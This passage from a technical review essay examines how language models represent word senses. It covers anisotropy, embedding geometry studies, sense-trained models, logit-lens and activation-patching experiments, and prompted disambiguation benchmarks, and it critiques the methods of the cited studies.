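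With a negative $\lambda$, I-STAR beat ordinary fine-tuning in 21 of 27 combinations of model and task, tied in one and lost in five. The average gain was only about 0.35 points. Rudman and Eickhoff tuned $\lambda$ and $\zeta$ for I-STAR, which ordinary fine-tuning doesn't have. If they chose the best values on the same data they used for the reported results, this search could account for much of the gain. The decline in performance as isotropy increases is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on picking the best setting.

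For comparison, they applied Gao and colleagues' cosine penalty to the last layer's hidden states. The penalty moved the mean towards the origin, mainly by changing a single coordinate. However, IsoScore* was still between 0.004 and 0.007 after fine-tuning on a sentiment task. Performance was lower than with ordinary fine-tuning in 20 of the 27 combinations. So neither reducing the mean offset nor evening out the variance generally improved performance.

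Rudman and Eickhoff compute the penalty from the hidden states of all layers pooled together, which makes it harder to interpret. If two layers have different means, the distance between them adds variance along one direction. A model could therefore lower the score by moving its layers apart, without changing how the vectors are distributed within any layer.

The tasks also limit what the results imply for word senses. Most involve choosing one of two to five answers about a whole sentence or pair of sentences, and a few directions are enough for that. Rudman and Eickhoff caution that fine-tuning gives a model little time to adapt, and that isotropy might have a different effect if training enforced it from the start.

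### Geometry and performance in 108 small models

Kulkarni and colleagues trained their models from scratch on up to 128 billion tokens of text. They used the design of OLMo, an open language model, in six sizes from 4 million to 75 million parameters (not counting embeddings). For each size, they trained 18 models that varied in batch size, weight decay, learning rate and amount of training data. They then compared the geometry of the output table and final hidden states with the models' performance.

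Training settings strongly affected geometry. Larger batches raised the effective rank of the output table and lowered its average cosine, but intermediate batch sizes gave the lowest loss. Stronger weight decay also raised the effective rank, yet the two smallest sizes performed best with weak decay. More training data appeared to raise the effective rank, but Kulkarni and colleagues increased the batch size along with the data, so we can't separate the two effects.

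The next table gives each measure's rank correlation with the loss on text like the training data. A negative value means that a higher score goes with better performance. The last column controls for model size and training settings.

| Measure | Simple correlation | Controlled correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank of the output table | −0.70 | −0.13 |
| Average cosine of the output table | 0.60 | −0.17 |
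| Partition score of the output table | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Effective rank of final hidden states | 0.77 | −0.12 |
| Average cosine of final hidden states | 0.39 | −0.03 |

Most of the apparent link between geometry and performance disappears with these controls. The partition score is still weakly linked to performance, but adding it to a prediction based on model size, computation and data explained only about 3% more of the variation in loss. A second analysis in the same paper gives somewhat different controlled values, including −0.26 for effective rank, so the exact figures are uncertain. The correlations are no more reliable for performance on code or after fine-tuning.

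Small Pythia models get worse near the end of training, and earlier researchers blamed the falling effective rank of the output table. Kulkarni and colleagues tested this by training an OLMo model with almost the same configuration as the 14-million-parameter Pythia, and it didn't get worse. When they used smaller batches and less data, the effective rank ended up much lower, though it fell more gradually than in Pythia, and performance still didn't decline. Low rank can therefore occur without this kind of failure. It may matter more after compression. Some of the smallest models had low rank and performed well, but lost much of that performance when the researchers stored their weights with fewer bits.

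These conclusions have several limits. The largest models are smaller than the base version of BERT, and effective rank might matter more at larger sizes. The controlled correlation between effective rank and loss was near zero in the smallest models and −0.48 in the largest. It was statistically significant only at the largest size, and with 18 models per size this is only a hint. The analysis concentrates on the output table and measures hidden states only for the last token in the final layer, while word senses are often easiest to separate in earlier layers. None of the tests concerns word senses. Kulkarni and colleagues also changed geometry only indirectly, through training settings that affect performance in other ways.

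### Models trained to separate senses

A few models are trained specifically on word meaning. In *MirrorWiC* (2021), Liu and colleagues train a model without sense labels to give a word matching vectors in two slightly altered versions of the same sentence, and vectors that differ from those of other words. They report substantial gains over the original models on WiC-style tests in several languages. XL-LEXEME (Cassotti, Siciliani and colleagues, 2023) starts from XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, and learns from labelled WiC pairs.

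Liétard and Loiseau (2025), in *CALE*, extended this training to pairs of different words. Using SemCor's labels, they trained models to judge whether two occurrences express the same concept. "Distinguish" and "recognize" can both mean telling things apart, for example, while "recognize" can also mean officially acknowledging a state. If $D$ is the cosine distance between two occurrences (1 minus their cosine) and $y$ is 1 for the same concept and 0 otherwise, the loss for a pair is

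$$\frac{1}{2}\left[ y D^2 + (1 - y) \max(0,\, m - D)^2 \right]$$

It draws pairs with the same concept together and pushes other pairs apart until their distance reaches a margin $m$.

Liétard and Loiseau tested the models on words and concepts that were not in the training data. The accuracy column below covers only pairs of occurrences of the same word, where guessing scores 50%. The silhouette score measures how well all occurrences cluster by concept, and a perfect score is 1.

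| Model | Accuracy on pairs of the same word | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, upper-middle layers | 59.1% | −0.06 |
| XL-LEXEME | 62.4% | −0.12 |
| CALE, from XLM-R | 65.9% | −0.04 |
| CALE, from ModernBERT | 66.6% | 0.04 |
| CALE, from XL-LEXEME | 67.2% | 0.00 |

The gains also carried over to measuring how much words' meanings changed over time. The researchers estimated each word's change by averaging the cosine distances between its uses from two periods. For 46 English words, the rank correlation between these estimates and human scores was 0.57 with XLM-R, 0.79 with XL-LEXEME and 0.71 with the version of CALE trained from XLM-R.

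Liétard and Loiseau examined anisotropy by plotting cosine distances before and after training. In XLM-R, even unrelated words were close together, and both XL-LEXEME and CALE moved them apart. In XLM-R, occurrences of one word with different meanings were also closer on average than synonyms with the same meaning (0.130 against 0.157), but after CALE training, the synonyms were closer (0.269 against 0.343). These distances reflect the average cosine but not how evenly the variance is spread, which a measure such as IsoScore would show.

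Sense separation improved as the average cosine fell, but this doesn't show that the lower cosine caused the improvement. Two randomly chosen words nearly always express different concepts, so a loss that pushes apart words for different concepts directly lowers the average cosine between random words. In the same training, the model also learns which differences in context indicate a different meaning. Liétard and Loiseau chose the decision threshold separately for each model, so uniformly high cosines wouldn't have lowered XLM-R's accuracy.

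A lower average cosine doesn't seem necessary either, since the most anisotropic model in Feng and colleagues' comparison, a version of Sheared-Llama, outperformed both sizes of BERT on WiC.

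## Interventions inside the model: are hidden sense distinctions used?

Replacing a word's late-layer vector with the same word's vector from another sentence can change a language model's prediction almost completely, even when the two vectors have fairly high cosine similarity. Predictions therefore depend on differences that cosine similarity understates. It is harder to show that these differences concern the word's sense.

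### Ratings that don't match the embeddings

*Lost in Disambiguation* (Capone, Auriemma and colleagues, 2024) compared instruction-tuned models' ratings of the similarity between uses of a polysemous word with the similarity of the models' own embeddings. According to Scott and colleagues' summary, the ratings followed human judgements moderately well but correlated only weakly with the embedding similarities. The models seemed to distinguish meanings that their embeddings did not clearly separate.

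Uniformly high cosines can't explain this mismatch, because compressing them all towards 1 leaves a correlation unchanged. Something must have altered the relative similarity of the pairs, possibly a dominant direction unrelated to meaning or a poor choice of layer. A model may also produce its rating from information that isn't in the ambiguous word's vector.

Cosine distances can follow human judgements closely in some models. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) tested the Pythia models on 504 sentence pairs such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb", for which people had rated how related the two meanings were. In each model's best layer, cosine distances explained 15% of the variation in ratings for the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, 52% for the 410-million version and 60% for the 6.9-billion version, compared with a human benchmark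 of 64%. The best layer in the 410-million model was the last one.

### How similar vectors can give opposite predictions

A token's logit is the dot product of its output vector $w_y$ and the final hidden state $h$, and it determines how likely the token is. Between two contexts $A$ and $B$, a token's logit changes by

$$w_y \cdot (h_A - h_B)$$

Any offset that the two hidden states share cancels out. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the states share an offset of length 10 and have separate components of length 1 at right angles, so their cosine is 0.990. Suppose also that there are only two tokens, whose output vectors have length 5, with the first token's pointing along the first component and the second token's along the second. The first token then has a probability of 99.3% in context $A$ and 0.7% in context $B$.

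The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same calculation to the hidden state from an earlier layer. It multiplies that state by the output table and converts the logits into probabilities, skipping the remaining layers. Repeating this at every layer shows how a prediction develops. The early readings are approximate because those layers may hold information in a form that later layers still have to convert.

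### Three decoders, layer by layer

Scott and colleagues applied the logit lens to GPT-2-Small (12 layers), Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) and Qwen2.5-32B (64 layers). They collected 190 pairs of sentences with homonyms, such as "bank" (of a river or for deposits), and 97 pairs with polysemes whose meaning had expanded over time, such as "mouse" and "cloud". They kept a pair only if the model's next-token predictions differed between the two contexts, which left 156 to 167 homonym pairs and 86 to 94 polyseme pairs per model.

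At each layer, they measured the cosine distance between the word's two hidden states and between the two sets of logits, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions. The table gives the results for homonyms, with means for GPT-2 and medians for the others. Some divergences in the larger models were infinite, so their values are ranks from 0 to 1.

| Model | Measure | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
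|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-Small | Distance between hidden states | 0.069 | 0.215 | 0.167 |
| GPT-2-Small | Divergence of predictions | 2.08 | 10.70 | 16.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Distance between hidden states | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Divergence of predictions (rank) | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distance between hidden states | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Divergence of predictions (rank) | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.89 |

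In all three models, the hidden states were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved partly back together, while the predictions diverged most at the end. Polysemes followed the same pattern. Scott and colleagues conclude that the distinction between senses remains in the late layers but becomes increasingly hard to detect with similarity measures. They propose this as the mechanism behind Capone and colleagues' result.

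Scott and colleagues overstate their conclusion. They write that predictions diverge most where the geometric separation is smallest, but the distances in late layers are at least as large as those in early layers. In Qwen, the distance rises again in the final layer, to 0.50. In Llama's late layers, the median distance is 0.48, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.52, so the separation is still visible.

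The proposed explanation of Capone and colleagues' result is also incomplete. A fall in average distance weakens a correlation only if it changes which pairs are closer together, and the layer averages don't show whether it does.

The distance between logits also fell in the late layers of Llama and Qwen, but in GPT-2 it kept rising, from 0.101 to 0.290 to 0.410 for polysemes. Logits are a linear transformation of the hidden state, so in GPT-2 the growing difference can be measured with cosine similarity once the vectors are in a different coordinate system.

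The divergences are suspiciously large. An average of 16.45 means that the tokens GPT-2 favours in one context are typically about 14 million times less likely in the other, which is hard to believe for the word after "bank" in two ordinary sentences. Scott and colleagues describe multiplying the hidden state by the output table but don't mention the normalisation that the model applies first. Hidden states usually get longer with depth, and without normalisation, longer states produce more extreme probabilities.

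For example, if the logits of two tokens are (1, 0) in one context and (0, 1) in the other, the divergence is 0.46. Multiplying all the logits by 10 raises the divergence to 10.0 but leaves the cosine between the two sets of logits at 0. Part of the steep rise in divergence may therefore reflect the length of the vectors rather than a sharper distinction between senses.

### Could anisotropy cause the late decline?

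Scott and colleagues did not correct their distances for anisotropy. They argue that this doesn't matter, because anisotropy in decoders peaks in the middle layers, where the distance between senses is also greatest. If anisotropy compresses distances, it should have reduced the peak in sense distance rather than created it.

The argument relies on the wrong measure. The middle-layer peak that Razzhigaev and colleagues reported concerns variance after subtracting the mean, but raw cosine distances depend more on the mean offset. The average cosine similarity between embeddings of randomly chosen words reflects that offset, and in GPT-2 it rises steeply towards the last layer.

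An offset multiplies cosine distances by about $1 - A$, where $A$ is the average random cosine. GPT-2's distance fell by 22% between the middle and late layers. If $A$ is 0.6 in the middle layers, as Ethayarajh found, a rise to 0.69 would be enough to cause the whole fall:

$$\frac{1 - 0.69}{1 - 0.6} \approx 0.78 \approx \frac{0.167}{0.215}$$

Timkey and van Schijndel's figures for GPT-2's last two layers make an increase of this size plausible. The calculation is rough because the figures come from different texts, but a longer offset may explain all of GPT-2's late decline.

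The evidence for a real decline in sense separation is stronger for Llama and Qwen. Ma and colleagues, who corrected for anisotropy, also found that homonyms moved closer together in the late layers of both model families.

### Sense, context and the next token

To check that the distances reflected meaning, Scott and colleagues compared the homonyms with words in reordered sentences, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". They ran this control only on Llama. The median distances for the reordered words were 0.113, 0.223 and 0.190 in the early, middle and late layers, well below the homonym distances of 0.483, 0.546 and 0.482.

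The control rules out word order as the main cause, but it doesn't rule out context. The reordered sentences contain the same words, whereas the homonym sentences usually have few words in common. Two sentences about different savings banks could also give "bank" quite different vectors. The missing comparison is between occurrences of a word with the same sense, in sentences that differ as much as the homonym sentences do.

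The same problem affects the predictions. In "The bank of the river was muddy", the word after "bank" is "of", while in "I need to go to the bank to deposit money" it is "to". Late hidden states help predict the next word, so two of them may differ because of grammar even if the sense is the same. Keeping only pairs with different predictions adds to the uncertainty, but it removed at most 18% of the homonym pairs, so it probably didn't create the overall pattern.

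Some of the sentences also reveal the sense only after the ambiguous word, so a decoder can't use that information in the word's vector. In the river sentence, only "The" precedes "bank", so the vector for "bank" can't reflect the river. The test sentences used with all three models include the pair "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs". The text is identical through "pen", so a decoder must produce the same vector for "pen" in every layer and the same predictions for the next word. Such a pair could pass the selection test only if the researchers compared predictions at some later word. Rivière and Trott avoided this problem by using only nouns preceded by the informative word, as in "marinated lamb".

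### Activation patching

The logit lens only observes a model, whereas activation patching changes it. The method has three steps:

1. Run the model on one sentence, the donor, and save the hidden state at a chosen layer and position.
2. Run the model on the other sentence, but replace the hidden state at that layer and position with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and compare the new prediction with the original predictions for both sentences.

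If the prediction moves towards the donor's, the replaced vector contains information that affects the output. Scott and colleagues patched 66 to 86 homonym pairs and 25 to 36 polyseme pairs per model, in both directions. One measure was the share of the ten most likely tokens that matched the donor's.

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-Small | 0.34 | 0.77–0.79 | 0.96–0.97 |
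| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28–0.34 | 0.73–0.78 | 0.95–0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.23–0.24 | 0.66–0.69 | 0.95 |

These figures are for homonyms, and the figures for polysemes were similar. The pairs could share up to 40% of their top tokens before patching, so the early values may show no transfer.

The other measure, swap effectiveness, compares how far the prediction has moved with how far it still has to go:

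$$\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{patched}} \,\Vert\, P_{\text{original}})}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{patched}} \,\Vert\, P_{\text{donor}})}$$

For homonyms in GPT-2, the median rose from 0.11–0.14 in the early layers to 820–1,033 in the late layers, so the patched prediction in the late layers was hundreds of times closer to the donor's prediction than to the original one.

Patching doesn't depend on cosines, so anisotropy can't distort the result. It confirms that two late vectors with fairly high cosine similarity can still lead to different predictions, as the earlier calculation showed was possible. But near-complete transfer in the last layers follows from how a decoder works. After the final layer, the prediction at a position depends only on the vector at that position, so replacing it with the donor's vector reproduces the donor's prediction exactly. The same would happen if the two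 vectors came from "cat" and "table", or from two uses of "bank" in the same sense. Late patching therefore shows that the vector as a whole affects the prediction, but it doesn't show that the sense information in the vector does.

The middle layers are more informative because later layers can still bring in context from the original sentence. A transfer of 66% to 79% means the patched vector outweighs much of that context. But here too, the vector includes everything the model has stored about the preceding words.

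The sentences make the result harder to interpret. Scott and colleagues give "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing" as an example of a patching pair. The vectors for "bank" are identical in these sentences, so exchanging them can't change anything. If they patched the last word instead, the exchange transferred "money" or "fishing" rather than a sense of "bank".

### Removing layers and attention heads

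Scott and colleagues also set the hidden states at one layer to zero and measured how much of the difference between the two contexts was lost in later layers. In GPT-2 and Qwen, zeroing an early layer removed nearly all of the distance between the word's hidden states, while zeroing a late layer removed about 5% to 11%. In Llama, zeroing never removed more than about 14% of the distance, but it reduced the divergence between predictions by 95% to 100% regardless of the layer.

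They interpret Llama's result as a sign that its representations are robust but its predictions are fragile. Vector length could also explain the result. If zeroing a layer shortens the hidden states but keeps the angle between them roughly the same, the divergence measured with an unnormalised logit lens will collapse. In the two-token example, shrinking the logits by a factor of 10 reduces the divergence by 95% without changing the cosine.

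Zeroing is also a blunt intervention. If it removes the hidden states of all tokens, the later layers receive nothing that distinguishes the two sentences, whatever the zeroed layer normally does. All the differences should then disappear in every model, so the smaller losses suggest that the procedure did not remove all the hidden states or that the averages include unaffected layers.

Rivière and Trott made a more specific change by disabling individual attention heads, the parallel units in a layer that pass information between tokens. They looked for heads that direct attention from the ambiguous noun to the word that settles its meaning, such as from "lamb" to "marinated". In the 14-million-parameter model, they found two such heads in layer 3 and disabled them by setting their query and key weights to zero. This reduced the share of human ratings that the model explained by 3 percentage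 points more than disabling two other heads in the same layer did. The intact model explained only 15% at the end of training.

Disabling six such heads in the 410-million-parameter model had a tiny average effect and none in the best layer. That model has 384 heads, so others can probably do the same thing. The experiment identifies one way context enters a word's vector, at least in a very small model. But it again measured cosine distances, so it doesn't show whether the model's predictions depend on those distances.

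### Changing only the sense

A stronger test would change the part of a vector that encodes the sense and leave the rest alone. *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces* (2026) comes closest to this with a method called ACROS, which separates a word's influence into several learned sense components. If component $k$ of the word at position $j$ contributes $C_{k,q,j} E_{k,j}$ at the answer position $q$, multiplying that contribution by $b$ changes the hidden state by

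$$\Delta h_k = g\,(b - 1)\, C_{k,q,j}\, E_{k,j}$$

where $g$ scales the change. The test used 5,161 cases in which people had suggested substitutes for a word in context. For one use of "article", they suggested "story", "piece", "report" and "item". The model then had to complete a prompt asking for a suitable substitute. Boosting the right sense component made the human suggestions more likely.

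This test gives better evidence than whole-vector patching because it changes only one component of one word. But ACROS learns its components, so they may not match WordNet senses or the way an ordinary model stores the distinction. The test also shows only that strengthening a component can steer a prediction. It doesn't show that the model would fail without that component.

*Perturbation* (2026) uses training as the intervention. It replaces an ambiguous word in one sentence with the invented word "glam", trains the model slightly on the result and measures how strongly the change carries over to other sentences. If two occurrences are related in the model, training on one should affect the other. The test covered 20 words with 100 sentences each. For "square", which had four senses, same-sense pairs scored higher than different-sense pairs 94% of the time, compared with 87% for last-layer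 cosine similarity. For this word, cosine similarity captured most of the distinction but missed some of what affected learning.

### What prompted disambiguation implies

Large models distinguish word senses very well when prompted to. GPT-5.5 scored 95.6% on lexEN, a benchmark of 4,861 ambiguous words in context on which Philippov and colleagues tested 57 models. In runs from June and July 2026, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came within a point of that score.

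Models have improved quickly since Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?*, reported a score of 83.2 for GPT-4o on an earlier version of the labels. The best model now scores 92.1 on that version. Navigli cites a human expert's score of 91.3 as evidence that models still fell short of people, but compares it only with GPT-4o's score. The expert answered only a sample of the items, so the human score isn't exactly comparable with the newer result.

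The prompts list the possible senses with the most frequent first, which could make the task too easy. When Philippov and colleagues shuffled the list, the accuracy of always choosing the first option fell from 61.6% to 25.2%, but GPT-5.5's accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. Meconi and colleagues report that even without a list, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B explained a word's meaning in context with up to 98% accuracy.

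A model can give different answers for two uses of a word only if its internal vectors differ somewhere. Accurate answers therefore show that the model has and uses information about the sense, but not that this information is in the ambiguous word's vector. When a model reads the definition "sloping land beside a body of water", it can compare the definition directly with "canoe" or "river" earlier in the prompt. A decoder may have to do this if those words come after "bank", because the vector for "bank" can't include information from later words.

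We also cannot infer the cosines between a model's hidden states from its prompted accuracy. Plisiecki (2026) argues more generally in *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* that vectors that work well for prediction can be poor measures of meaning.

Gemma 4 31B scored 93.4% on lexEN with its reasoning mode on and 92.4% with it off, so written reasoning explains little of the success, and most of the disambiguation takes place in the hidden states. Because the model's weights are public, researchers could test this directly. During such a prompt, they could replace only the ambiguous word's vector with one from a sentence that uses the word in a different sense, and check whether the chosen definition changes. Vectors from sentences with the same sense would serve as a control.
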